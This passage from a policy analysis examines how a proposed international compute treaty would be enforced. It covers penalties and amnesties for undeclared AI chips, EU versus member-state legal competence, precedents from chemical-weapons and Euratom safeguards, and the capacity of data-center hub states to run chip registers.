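A fine of twice the chips' value would be far too harsh for a typing error, and errors will be as common as they are in chemical declarations. BIS found in 2006 that some declarations were wrong because headquarters staff had prepared them from sales figures instead of production. A cloud provider's finance department could easily make a similar mistake by counting the chips on its invoices when some were still in a warehouse. BIS had those companies amend their declarations. It also answered 338 requests to determine whether a chemical was covered and made 81 visits to help plants understand the rules.

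The chemical act penalizes only a "willful" failure, which protects owners who have never heard of it. Export law is harsher. Coastal, a semiconductor equipment maker, sold goods to two subsidiaries of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC that were on the American blacklist. According to Mondaq's *BIS settles with semiconductor equipment manufacturer that exported EAR99 technology*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) alleged that Coastal either had no formal compliance procedures or did not know it needed licenses, but still imposed a $1.7 million penalty. It suspended payment for a year because Coastal could not afford it, and ordered training for the staff responsible.

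Britain's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* offers a good compromise. It lets the government serve a notice demanding information. Anyone who fails to comply without a reasonable excuse can be fined, and anyone who knowingly gives a false answer can go to prison for up to two years. The notice removes most doubt about whether the owner knew of the duty. A compute authority could send such a notice to every address on its energy lists and every buyer in the sales records.

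No government has proposed a scale of fines for undeclared chips. Under one possible scale, an owner that corrected its own mistake would pay nothing, and an owner up to 14 days late would get a reminder.

| Failure | Penalty | 24 H100s at a university | 2,048 in the Iowa hall | 100,000 at one site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 14 days late | $10 a day per H100-equivalent | $240 a day | $20,480 a day | $1 million a day |
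| Knowingly hidden or falsely declared | up to twice the price of the chips | $1.5 million | $128 million | $6.2 billion |

If the authority doesn't know how many chips an owner has, it could estimate the number from invoices or electricity use and base the penalty on that estimate until the owner files a declaration. Tax offices do much the same to people who don't send in a return.

The daily fine alone would not be enough. An H100 that rents for $2 an hour earns up to $48 a day, so an owner could pay the $10 fine and keep the cluster undeclared. If the owner still has not filed after, say, 30 days, the authority should ask a court to order the owner to file the declaration.

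### Amnesty for self-reporting

When a register opens, some owners will already have broken another law, for example by buying smuggled chips. Others will miss the first deadline and then worry about being fined if they file late. An amnesty gives both groups a way to come forward.

From 2009 to 2018 the American tax authority ran a series of amnesties for undeclared foreign bank accounts. People who came forward paid their back taxes and a reduced penalty, and generally avoided prosecution. About 56,000 took part and paid $11.1 billion. The main penalty rose from 20% of the highest balance in 2009 to 25% in 2011 and 27.5% in 2012, which rewarded those who came forward early. Fear of exposure drove much of the participation, because the Swiss bank UBS had agreed in 2009 to hand over thousands of customers' names. A compute amnesty should therefore open when the authority has the sales records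 and has told owners that it has them.

The discount for self-reporting also has to be large. The Bureau's *Guidance on Charging and Penalty Determinations in Settlement of Administrative Enforcement Cases* lists responses to export violations ranging from no action or a warning letter to an administrative case and a referral to prosecutors. The Bureau can weigh a company's record of cooperation in disclosing violations when it sets a fine, according to the Federal Register (2024). But self-reporting can be expensive. Exyte disclosed its own violations and paid $1.5 million on transactions worth about $2.8 million, according to the law firm Troutman.

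At that rate, an owner of undeclared chips would pay about 54% of their value for coming forward. If the fine for being caught was twice their value, staying silent would be cheaper on average whenever the chance of being caught was below 27%. The owner of 100 second-hand chips in the earlier table would therefore keep quiet. During the first filing period, an amnesty should require only a declaration, with no payment. Owners of smuggled chips would also need a promise that export officials would not prosecute them based on the form. Export officials would complain, with some justification, that this rewarded smugglers, but they could still pursue the sellers.

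A permanent amnesty would defeat its purpose because owners could wait to declare their clusters until they heard that an inspector was coming. After the initial amnesty period, only owners who file before receiving an inspection notice should get a reduced penalty.

### Personal liability

A company in liquidation can't pay a fine, as the British case showed, and a financing vehicle with no staff may have no assets except the chips. A very large company can pay, but its managers may treat the fine as a business expense. Holding individuals responsible helps in both cases. The statute could require a named officer to sign each declaration and punish the officer for a knowingly false one. US federal law already makes it a crime to lie to an agency, with up to five years in prison.

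The British rule on neglect reaches further because it covers directors who never asked whether anyone had filed. This seems fair for a site with thousands of chips, but at a university it could mean prosecuting a professor who had bought two servers and ignored a letter, so a minimum size would be sensible. The law should also require the declaration to be signed by someone senior enough to demand the inventory. Otherwise, companies will pass the form to a junior employee who signs whatever the data-center staff send.

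### Cutting off chips or electricity

A ban on deliveries of new chips can hurt a growing company more than any fine in the earlier table of laws and bills, except the export-control fines and those based on turnover. If 100,000 H100s would earn $2 an hour each, every day of delay costs the company up to $4.8 million in revenue, nearly five times the maximum daily fine in H.R. 10950. The ban can end the day the company files, which gives it a reason to file quickly.

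American chemical law would not allow a ban on hardware deliveries to a company over a missing form. Under Part 719, the Bureau can deny a company export privileges under the chemical rules only after a conviction for a chemical weapons offense. A compute statute would have to create its own power to ban deliveries, and suppliers would have to check for a filing receipt before each one. A ban might push some companies toward smugglers. It should exempt replacements for broken parts at declared sites, so that a provider that has declared nine halls and forgotten the tenth can keep the nine running.

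Denying electricity is a blunter penalty. Refusing a new grid connection harms only the applicant, and the Texas audit suggests that developers respond to it. Disconnecting a working data center also cuts off its other customers, perhaps including a hospital that keeps its records there, and may punish a building owner who did nothing wrong. Disconnection would not stop a site with its own gas turbines. A narrower order would require the operator to switch off only the undeclared chips and let inspectors confirm that they stay off.

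## Whether the EU or its member states would implement the treaty

In most countries, the government that signed a compute treaty would also write the declaration law and set the penalties. The 27 members of the European Union have given the EU part of their lawmaking power, so France might sign the treaty and then find that only the EU could legislate to carry it out. No court has considered whether this would be true of a register of AI chips. The best guides are the EU's founding treaties, its court's rulings and three earlier agreements.

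### Exclusive competence, shared competence and mixed agreements

Competence is the EU's term for legal power. Where the EU has exclusive competence, as it does over trade policy, its member states may not legislate or make treaties without its permission. Where competence is shared, as it is over energy and the internal market, members may act until the EU does. Other matters, including national security, remain the members' responsibility. A mixed agreement is a treaty that both the EU and its members join, usually because it covers matters in more than one of these categories.

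The EU can gain exclusive power to conclude a treaty by passing internal laws on the same subject. In 1969 it adopted rules on the working hours of truck and bus crews while its member states were negotiating the European Road Transport Agreement on the same subject. The Commission, the EU's executive, sued, and in its 1971 *ERTA* judgment the Court of Justice held that once common rules exist, member states may not "assume obligations which might affect those rules or alter their scope" (quoted by the legal scholar Hillion). Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union now contains this rule. It also gives the EU exclusive power when an EU law provides for concluding the treaty, or when the EU needs the treaty to exercise its internal powers.

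The Court of Justice (1994) held that the EU's power to make internal rules doesn't make its treaty power exclusive until it has made those rules. A treaty doesn't have to contradict the rules for the EU's power to become exclusive. According to *External relations of the European Union and its member states*, exclusivity can follow when a treaty falls into an area that EU rules largely cover. *The ECJ Clarifies EU's Authority over Copyright Law* describes a two-step test, in which the Court first compares the treaty's provisions with existing EU rules, then asks whether joining the treaty would affect the uniform application of those rules.

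### Whether the AI Act already covers clusters

The argument that only the EU could join a compute treaty has three premises:

1. The EU has common rules on AI.
2. Those rules largely cover what the treaty covers.
3. A member that joined alone would affect them.

The AI Act of 2024 makes the first premise true, but the second is doubtful for a register of hardware. The act's compute threshold of 10^25 operations applies to the training of a model, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52*. The other duties for these models, such as technical documentation and risk assessment, also fall on developers, and none requires a cluster's owner to report its chips.

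The two sets of companies overlap only partly. A developer that trains a model in Texas and sells it in France must notify the Commission, while a landlord or cloud provider in Frankfurt does not have to, whatever its customers train. On the MIRI drafters' assumptions, 2,048 H100s in Frankfurt would reach their draft's ceiling of 10^24 operations in less than six days and the AI Act's threshold in about 57 days.

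The European Commission could reply that the act settles AI regulation as a whole, since its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) says that the act "fully harmonises" the rules for AI. The Council of the European Union, where the member governments sit, was more cautious a year later. Its *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) describes the act's rules as "generally based on full harmonisation" and as covering selling AI systems, putting them into service and using them. A count of chips in a building is probably none of these, so the EU and its member states probably still share the power to require one.

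The case for exclusive EU competence is much stronger for the treaty's limits on training than for its register. The AI Act lets a developer train a model with more than 10^25 operations if it manages the risks, whereas the MIRI draft would forbid any run above 10^24. If France alone accepted the ban, a developer could train a model in Italy that it could not train in France, although the same EU rules apply in both countries. The Court would probably see this as affecting common rules. A treaty that combined the ban with a register would therefore fall partly under exclusive EU competence and partly under shared competence.

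### Trade, energy and the internal market

Trade policy would cover the movement of chips into and out of the EU. Article VI of the MIRI draft restricts sales of chips, and the EU already regulates exports of goods with military uses. A cluster that stays in Frankfurt is much harder to fit into trade policy. The Commission has argued for a broad reading of trade policy before, in a case on a trade agreement with Singapore. It told the Court of Justice (2016) that the EU could conclude the whole agreement alone, mostly under its trade powers. In 2017 the Court accepted this for most of the agreement, but not for all of its investment provisions.

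Energy law gives the EU a weaker basis for implementing the treaty. The EU's energy reporting scheme for data centers records their power demand, but a law's legal basis depends on its main aim. A duty to list serial numbers for an arms-control body would have little to do with energy.

The internal market is the most promising legal basis for an EU law on clusters. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU harmonize national laws that would otherwise obstruct trade between members. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on June 3, relies on this article on the grounds that national differences over permits and public purchasing fragment the market. The Commission could make a similar argument if the 27 member states each set up a different chip register.

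That proposal would have the Commission monitor the computing capacity available in the EU, but its monitoring article doesn't require operators to report anything. Parliament and the Council could add a reporting duty before they adopt the proposal. Its second legal basis, industrial policy, doesn't allow harmonization of national laws, so the duty would have to rest on Article 114 alone.

Two cases about personal data show how far Article 114 might reach. In 2006 the Court annulled the EU's approval of an agreement under which airlines sent passenger records to the United States, because the transfer served public security and the internal market could not justify it. In 2009 it upheld a directive that made telephone and internet companies keep records for the police, because the directive regulated the companies' own business and not what the police did with the records. (It struck the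 directive down in 2014 for violating privacy.)

A duty to keep and file an inventory of chips resembles the 2009 directive, and sending the register to a foreign treaty body resembles the airline agreement. An EU regulation could therefore cover collection and leave each government to send its own entries abroad. If that failed, Article 352 lets the EU act where no other article gives it the power, but only if the Council agrees unanimously.

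### The reservation for national security

Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. A government that opposed an EU register could argue that a treaty meant to prevent a dangerous arms race was entirely a matter of national security.

The national security argument for leaving implementation to member states is strong for clusters run by armed forces and intelligence agencies. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for national security, and the EU treaties let a member state withhold information if its release would harm essential security interests. The argument is weak for commercial clusters. In 2020 the EU Court of Justice rejected Britain's claim that EU law did not apply to an order making telecommunications companies pass data to British intelligence agencies, because the order imposed a duty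 on private companies whose business EU law regulated. A requirement that cloud providers declare their chips would also fall on such companies.

Member states could keep military clusters out of an EU register, but could not exclude commercial ones merely by citing security. They could still refuse, for political reasons, to give the EU the task of implementing the treaty.

### How three earlier agreements divided the work

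#### The chemical convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention is open only to states, so the EU could not join it. Each member state passed its own law and chose its own office to collect declarations. German companies file with the federal office that handles export controls, and Irish companies file with the workplace safety regulator. The arrangement works, but the treaty body receives 27 national declarations from EU members, and a company with plants in several countries deals with several offices.

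Member states could keep this model for compute even where the EU had exclusive competence, because when the EU cannot join a treaty, its members may join on its behalf if they coordinate their positions.

#### Euratom

Nuclear material is the opposite case. The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, has the same members as the EU but its own founding treaty of 1957, which requires the European Commission to ensure that nobody diverts nuclear material from its declared use. The current rules are in *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025). Operators report to the Commission electronically, and the Commission may pass this information to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

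The operator of a new installation has to declare its technical characteristics at least 200 days before the first nuclear material arrives, and then normally reports every change in inventory monthly, within 15 days of the month's end. This is more frequent than the 90-day updates in the MIRI draft, and operators have long worked with such rules. The regulation measures material in "effective kilograms", which multiply the weight of enriched uranium by the square of its enrichment, so 25 kilograms enriched to 20% count as one. H100-equivalents similarly adjust a count of chips for their computing performance.

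Several details of the regulation would suit a chip register:

- Holders of small amounts can form a group, for which a national authority files one declaration. A few universities with two or three servers each could do the same.
- If a foreign company controls an installation, its local management has to meet the duties.
- Brokers must keep records of their deals for at least five years after a contract expires, which would help trace second-hand chips.
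- Carriers may hand over material only against a signed receipt.

The regulation also divides responsibility for declarations that cover whole sites. Under the Additional Protocol, each member state without nuclear weapons appoints a representative for every site, who collects and files the information. The operators remain responsible for its accuracy. The first site declaration is due within 120 days, 60 days before the state's own 180-day deadline.

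Euratom's safeguards rules exempt installations and material that France, the one member state with nuclear weapons, assigns to defense. Where a plant might serve both civil and military purposes, France and the Commission agree on the procedures. A compute regulation could take the same approach to a data center that rents some racks to an army.

Under the Euratom treaty, the Commission can also punish violations by issuing warnings, withdrawing financial or technical help, placing the operator under an outside administrator for up to four months, or removing nuclear material. It cannot impose fines. In 1990 the Commission placed a German fuel plant under administration after the plant mistakenly shipped enriched uranium to the United States.

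Copying Euratom would take time, because no article of the ordinary EU treaties gives the Commission a similar task for computers. Even revising Euratom's existing rules was slow. According to the European Commission's *New Euratom Safeguards Regulation* (2025), the Commission proposed the changes in December 2023 and they took effect on July 6, 2025. Many of the new forms apply only from October 2028.

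The international process was even slower. The safeguards agreement is a mixed agreement, joined by both Euratom and its member states without nuclear weapons. They signed its Additional Protocol in September 1998, and the protocol took effect on April 30, 2004, after every party had completed its approval procedures.

#### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organization with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. The EU signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy on September 5, 2024, the day it opened for signature. The Council of the EU approved the convention on April 21, 2026, and the EU has since ratified it at a ministerial meeting in Moldova, according to CADE's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention*.

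The Council found that the convention overlapped so much with the AI Act that joining it might affect common EU rules. The EU therefore had exclusive competence and joined without its member states. The decision says that the EU will carry out the convention only through the AI Act and other EU law, without separate implementing laws in the 27 member states. This is the most direct use of Article 3(2) for an AI treaty so far, but it is a poor guide to a compute treaty.

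First, the EU had already written the AI Act. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reports that Commission officials deliberately slowed the negotiations until they had a mandate, and that compliance with the AI Act would satisfy the convention. The EU could therefore agree to the text knowing it would need little or no new legislation. A compute register, by contrast, would require duties that no EU law contains.

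Second, the convention excludes activities that protect national security, and the Council told the Commission not to discuss them at the convention's meetings. National security would be harder to leave out of a compute treaty, because military clusters would be among the first things China and the United States asked about.

The member states also protected their position for the next treaty. The decision says that the division of powers in any future AI agreement depends on that agreement's features, and it stresses the "direct and active role" of the member states alongside the EU. The EU will ask for 27 votes in the convention's governing body, one for each member state. If it doesn't get them, the Commission should propose that the member states join the convention too.

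### A regulation, a directive or 27 national laws

A treaty like the MIRI draft would most likely become a mixed agreement, which both the EU and its member states join. The EU would join for the training limits and trade rules, and the member states for the rest. The treaty would have to allow organizations as well as states to join. If the treaty covered only matters on which the EU and its member states share competence, the Council could choose whether the EU joined alone.

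An EU regulation applies directly to companies, while a directive sets a result that member states must achieve through their own laws. The table compares the routes by which companies could be required to make declarations, none of which exists for AI chips.

| Route | Who receives a company's declaration | Evidence on speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 national laws | an office that each state chooses | the slowest parliament sets the pace | different forms and definitions |
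| Directive | an office that each state chooses | often two years for national laws after adoption | states can add stricter rules |
| Regulation with national offices | an office that each state names under common rules | the AI Act took over three years from proposal to adoption | uneven enforcement |
| Regulation with direct reporting | the Commission | the same, plus new staff and systems | governments may not accept it |

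If operators reported directly to the EU, the obvious recipient would be the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on the largest models. The office has experts on training AI models but no inspectors who count equipment. The Commission's nuclear inspectors have that skill, but their authority doesn't cover computers. The Commission would therefore have to hire or reassign staff. For comparison, it expects to need 25 people for the whole Cloud and AI Development Act, 15 of whom already work there.

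None of the ordinary routes would meet a 120-day deadline unless the laws were ready before the treaty took effect. The EU has an emergency power, Article 122, that lets the Council act on a Commission proposal without Parliament's approval. In summer 2022 the Council used it to adopt a gas-saving regulation 16 days after the Commission proposed it. But Article 122 is for economic difficulties such as shortages, and a register of chips doesn't fit that description well.

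National laws could fill the gap, but they also carry a legal risk. EU law on online services generally lets a provider follow the rules of the country where it is established. In 2024 the EU Court of Justice ruled that Italy could not make online platforms based in other member states join an Italian register and report on their finances. A cloud provider could use that ruling against a national chip register. The government would answer that its law concerned machines in a local building, whatever service they provided. The government's argument is better, and the law would support it best by placing the duty on whoever operates the hardware and not mentioning cloud services.

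It would probably be best for member states to agree on one declaration form and one definition of a cluster, pass short national laws that use them, and later replace those laws with an EU regulation. But once the EU had legislated, its competence over clusters could become exclusive, and member states could then no longer change their treaty commitments alone. Governments that wanted to keep that control would have a reason to delay the regulation.

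### One company in three member states

Suppose a Dutch cloud provider has 2,048 H100s in Frankfurt, 512 in Dublin and one eight-chip server in Eindhoven. Fast links connect the three sites, so they form a single cluster of 2,568 chips under MIRI's definition.

If each state counted only the chips on its own territory, the provider would file in Germany and Ireland but not in the Netherlands, where its eight chips fall below the threshold of 16. The registers would then show 2,560 chips. If Dutch law also counted linked chips abroad, the Dutch register would show all 2,568, and 2,560 of them would be registered twice. Missing eight chips is a small error, but a company could spread hundreds of eight-chip servers over several countries.

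A directive could fix the definition by requiring each state to count a site if it belongs to a larger network anywhere in the EU. The provider would then file 12 declarations a year with three offices.

A regulation could let the operator file with one authority, as the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act does for providers seeking official recognition of a service. The provider applies to the authority in the state where it is established, other members' authorities have 60 days to object, and the Commission can settle a dispute. That delay is tolerable for a certificate but too long for a register that changes every 90 days. The Dutch authority also could not send its inspectors into the Frankfurt hall without German consent. It would be better for each host state's authority to receive the entry for its own site, with a common reference number linking the three entries.

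With direct reporting, the provider would file four declarations a year with the Commission, each listing three addresses and the links between them. If the provider moved 500 chips from Frankfurt to Dublin, the Commission would see them leave one site and arrive at the other. Under separate national laws, the German office would see only the departure and the Irish office only the arrival, and someone would have to compare their records.

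## States with many data centers and small administrations

The Dutch provider's 512 chips in Dublin would be a small entry on Ireland's long list of declared clusters. Data centers used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, much of it to serve customers in other countries. Ireland is a hub state, meaning one that hosts far more data-center capacity than its own economy uses. A compute treaty would rely on hub states, some with small governments, to register chips that mostly belong to foreign owners.

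Implementation capacity is a state's ability to carry out a treaty at home. A compute register requires four kinds of it:

- a law that makes operators file and punishes those that don't
- enough staff to send out forms and chase late ones
- someone with the technical skill to judge whether a list of chips and links is plausible
- access to customs, electricity and company records to compare with the declarations

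A state also has to be willing to enforce the declaration requirement. Outsiders cannot easily tell an unwilling government from an overworked one, because both produce an empty register. Training and money can help an overworked government but not an unwilling one.

### The chemical treaty's record

In the latest OPCW (2026) count, 131 of the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have reported laws that cover all the "initial measures", 36 have reported laws that cover some of them, and 26 have no law or haven't reported one. The OPCW published the count in March 2026, almost 29 years after the treaty took effect. The initial measures, which include a ban with penalties and reports on trade in the listed chemicals, are only the minimum for a state with no chemical weapons and no plants to declare.

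According to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 107 states had complete laws in 2013. The number has since grown by about two a year, and at that pace the 62 states still without complete laws would need more than 30 years to pass them.

Even 131 may be too high, because states report on their own laws. In 2025, 136 states answered the OPCW's yearly questionnaire, and the OPCW kept the status it already had on record for most of the others. Comoros counts as complete based on an update from 2011. Some states that answered described weaker laws than they had reported before, which the OPCW attributes partly to poor record-keeping.

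States found it much easier to name an office than to pass a law. By July 2025 every member except Somalia had a national authority, so 26 of the 27 states then without a law had an office with nothing to enforce. Counting national authorities would therefore make a compute treaty look almost fully implemented when most of the work remained.

The OPCW says the delays happen because some governments have more urgent business, elections bring in ministers who have never heard of the treaty, ministries disagree, and officials who know the subject leave. Only "a few" countries say they lack people who can draft the law. Most of these problems come from a lack of attention, and rich countries have them too. Iceland, which joined in 1997, still has only a partial law, as do Andorra and San Marino.

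The Marshall Islands joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004 and still had no law implementing it 21 years later. In July 2025, a delegation that included three members of its parliament spent three days at the OPCW's headquarters, and the law passed in September. The program picks states that are already close to passing a law, so this one might have passed without the visit. But the law passed within two months of the visit after a 21-year delay, which suggests the visit may have helped.

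It is harder to tell from the record whether a state is unwilling to pass a law. Only nine of the 27 states without a law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention answered the 2025 questionnaire, though 25 of them had told the OPCW at some point that they had a draft. Equatorial Guinea's latest update dates from 2007. The Gambia, Niger and Somalia have dropped their old drafts and are starting again. A draft could sit for 18 years because the government doesn't want the law, or because it has a civil war, an epidemic or a debt crisis to deal with. Few of these states have much of a chemical industry to protect, so they have little reason to resist. A state whose economy depends on data centers would have more reason to resist a law requiring operators to declare compute clusters.

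States with a working declaration system mostly use it. According to the OPCW, 24 states filed 2026 forecasts for facilities that make Schedule 1 chemicals, the most dangerous group, and three filed late. That is one in eight, compared with about one in four for the general yearly declarations.

### Resolution 1540 and simplified nuclear safeguards

A treaty binds only the states that join it, but the UN Security Council can bind all 193 UN members. It did so in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. The United States and China could propose a similar resolution for compute, which neither would then veto.

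Resolution 1540 also asks states to report the steps they have taken or intend to take. According to the 1540 Committee (2025), which oversees the resolution, 185 states had reported and eight had not. The total was unchanged in March 2026, according to Security Council Report (2026). Because a report can consist of intentions, the total is weak evidence of working laws. Only 48 states had drawn up national plans by August 2025, according to UN Press. The United Nations counts 156 states with a contact person for the resolution, which leaves 37 without a contact more than 20 years after it was adopted.

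Help has also been slow. At the August 2025 briefing, the 1540 Committee had 33 requests for assistance from 24 states, and its group of experts had vacancies. The committee has since published its first technical guide to export controls, according to UNODA's *1540 in Focus* (2026). The guide is voluntary and came at least 21 years after Resolution 1540. A compute resolution would bind every state on the day it passed, but each state would still need laws and staff to carry it out.

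Nuclear safeguards require less of states that have little to declare. Nearly 100 states have a small quantities protocol, an agreement with the IAEA that suspends most reporting and inspection rules while a state holds very little nuclear material. The original version excused states even from providing an initial list of their material, so the IAEA could not check that they qualified. In 2005 the agency's board revised the protocol to require the list, allow inspections and make states notify the agency as soon as they decide to build a nuclear facility. The change applies only to states that accept it, and roughly 20 still had the old version in the mid-2020s. Saudi Arabia kept the old version for years while it was building a research reactor in Riyadh, and gave it up only at the end of 2024.

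A compute treaty could let a state with no covered cluster file one statement a year instead of four registers. The Saudi case suggests that the exemption should end before the first large delivery of chips. A company can install a thousand chips in an existing building within weeks, while a reactor takes years to build.

### Four hub states

The OPCW counts all four states in the table as having complete chemical weapons laws. The capacities are official and industry estimates from 2024 and 2025, so current capacity is probably higher, especially in Malaysia. The estimates include data centers with no AI chips because none of the four governments publishes a count of those chips. None has chosen an office to collect compute declarations, so the last column lists a possible one, the office that already handles export controls.

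| State | Data-center capacity | Who runs most of it | Office that could collect declarations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | about 1.2 gigawatts | Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | the enterprise ministry |
| Singapore | 1.4 gigawatts | American and local companies | Singapore Customs |
| Malaysia | at least 0.5 gigawatts, with several more planned | mostly foreign landlords | the trade ministry |
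| United Arab Emirates | a few tenths of a gigawatt, with a 5-gigawatt campus planned | Khazna, an Emirati company | Executive Office for Control and Non-Proliferation |

Ireland has about 80 data centers, and a few American companies own most of the capacity. The workplace safety regulator, which collects the chemical declarations, has no particular knowledge of computers, but the enterprise ministry knows which goods need export licenses. The electricity grid operator knows every large site, and Dublin's grid is so full that a company can't add one there without the operator noticing.

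Singapore is the best prepared of the four. Its customs service both licenses sensitive exports and serves as the national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, two jobs that the United States splits between departments. Because land and power are scarce, companies must also compete for government approval to build new data centers. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers, probably containing Nvidia chips, that had gone on to Malaysia.

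Companies in Singapore are billed for far more chips than are delivered there. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia billed about 18% of its revenue to customers in Singapore but shipped less than 2% there. A treaty body that compared sales invoices with Singapore's register would find a large gap because most of the chips were delivered elsewhere. It would need delivery addresses to check whether any of the missing chips were in undeclared clusters.

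Malaysia, with 34 million people and a large civil service, hardly has a small administration. Its trade ministry runs export controls under a 2010 law. Since July 2025 it has required 30 days' notice before anyone exports, transships or moves American AI chips through the country, compared with 14 days in the MIRI draft. The disclosure duty that the trade minister announced in November 2026 would cover chips coming in, and the two rules together would make a fair start on a register. Many of the data centers are in Johor, near Singapore, and foreign landlords rent halls in them to other foreign companies, some of them Chinese. The ministry would therefore depend on landlords to find out who controls the chips.

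The United Arab Emirates has the fewest operators, but their ownership poses the most awkward problem for regulators. Khazna belongs mostly to G42, an Emirati technology group whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. An official who found a mistake in G42's declaration would be correcting one of the most powerful people in the country. The US government has some influence over G42, though. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed the company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips on condition that it met security and reporting requirements.

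### Whether small states are the weak point

Size does not appear to determine whether a state passes a complete law to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention. Niue, with fewer than 2,000 people, has a complete law by the OPCW's count, while Nigeria, with more than 200 million, has a partial one. All 23 Eastern European members, including Moldova and Montenegro, have complete laws. The United States, with far more officials than any of them, was in breach for its first three years under the convention because of an unrelated dispute in Congress.

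A hub state would also probably need only a few officials to handle declarations. If each of Ireland's 80 or so data centers filed four updates a year, an office would receive about 320, which is close to the 350 or so organizations that Britain's chemical team contacts each year. Colocation customers would add to this. If every site had ten customers with clusters above the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, which is probably too many, the office would receive 3,200 updates a year. At two hours each, these would require about four full-time officials, which any of the four governments could afford. Large sites are also easy to find, and their operators have lawyers who read the rules.

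Technical skill is harder to obtain, because an engineer who understands cluster networks can earn several times an official's salary at the companies that have to declare their clusters. But a state needs few of these engineers if the treaty body sends inspectors and compares serial numbers centrally.

Dependence on the operators is a much better reason to worry about these states than a shortage of staff or skill. Three companies paid 46% of Ireland's corporation tax in 2024. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect about €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple. The Irish government valued its reputation among investors more than the money, so it challenged the order in court. It lost in 2024.

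Ireland's data protection regulator offers a closer comparison, because it polices American technology companies on behalf of the whole EU, much as an Irish compute office would for other treaty members. The regulator found that Meta had violated the law in transferring personal data to the United States, but it did not propose a fine. Regulators in other member states objected, and their joint board overruled it. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion. It had the legal power, staff and evidence to impose a fine, but did so only after outside pressure. The regulator may have been protecting investment, or it may have sincerely thought a fine unnecessary, but a treaty partner would have been equally dissatisfied.

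Companies do move when a host becomes stricter. Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022, and much of the demand went to Johor. But that pause stopped construction altogether, whereas a declaration takes an operator a few dozen hours a year, and few companies would move a billion-dollar cluster to avoid that work. They might move it to avoid the training limits that declarations help to enforce, which would tempt some hosts to keep a careless register.

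The states most likely to cause trouble are of two kinds. Some are hubs whose governments profit from the operators or, as in the Emirates, are closely tied to them. Others have no law yet and are about to receive chips. Kenya, for example, had no chemical law in July 2025, and in May 2024 Microsoft and G42 announced a data center there that would run on geothermal power and start at 100 megawatts. If that project or a similar one goes ahead, Kenya could have room for tens of thousands of H100s before its parliament debates a compute bill. Iceland has cheap power, a partial chemical law and an existing data-center industry.

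### What could help

#### Model laws and technical assistance

A model law is a text that a parliament can adopt by filling in the blanks. It saves the most time for the few states that lack drafters, but a state can't always adopt it whole. The OPCW found that some countries couldn't fit all of the Chemical Weapons Convention's definitions into their laws, either because of their drafting style or because they put the ban on chemical weapons in a general penal code.

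After Novichok agents were added to the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists in June 2020, each member country had to make sure its own law covered them. Five years later, 82 of the 193 members had done so and 12 were working on it. The other 99 had either not acted or not told the OPCW. Countries whose laws refer to the convention's list may need to do nothing when it changes, while those that copied the list into a statute have to amend it. A model compute law should therefore refer to the AI treaty's current threshold wherever a country's constitution allows it.

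The OPCW reviews draft laws on request and pairs experienced national authorities with newer ones. Its 2025 report lists exchange visits between India and Kenya, Malaysia and Sri Lanka, and the United States and Guatemala. Malaysia, one of the hub states, is thus already teaching another country how to collect declarations. Britain has mentored Zambia's authority and now works with Ghana's, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties*. Zambia's law is complete, while Ghana's is partial. The OPCW has also drafted "Know Your Customer" guidelines for chemical sellers, meant for small firms and states with limited resources. Chip resellers could use similar guidelines.

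Britain, which calls itself the OPCW's largest voluntary donor for 2024 to 2026, announced only about £230,000 in November 2026 for chemical safety, laboratories and technical expertise across the Chemical Weapons Convention's members, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. That is roughly the price of ten H100s. A levy of 0.01% on AI chip sales would raise far more. Nvidia's data-center revenue alone was $89 billion in the quarter to July 2026, and 0.01% of that is $8.9 million.

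A treaty body can help small administrations inexpensively by giving them their past declarations. The OPCW's online reporting platform shows each state its answers from earlier years, so a new official can build on a predecessor's work. A compute treaty body could send each state its previous register to correct every 90 days, which would also make unexplained deletions easy to see.

#### Shared authorities and direct filing

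Small neighboring states can share experts without giving up their legal powers, as five Caribbean states have done for telecommunications since 2000. A joint body in Saint Lucia gives technical advice, and each state's own commission issues the licenses. A Pacific or Caribbean compute office could work the same way. A shared office suits data center hubs less well, because they compete for the same investors. Singapore and Malaysia would still gain from a joint list of data centers linked across the Johor Strait.

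Operators could also file directly with the treaty body, as nuclear operators in the EU file with the European Commission. The host state would receive a copy. This would spare the host state most of the office work and make it harder for a ministry friendly to an operator to omit a declaration. However, an operator in a country with no declaration law would still have no legal duty to file, and the treaty body couldn't fine it. Governments that treat data center locations as secret, as the Emirates might, would probably refuse direct filing.

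#### Deadlines with consequences

In October 2003, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed that every member should have laws in place to implement it by November 2005. Those that missed the deadline faced no consequences, and more than 20 years later, 62 still haven't reported a complete law.

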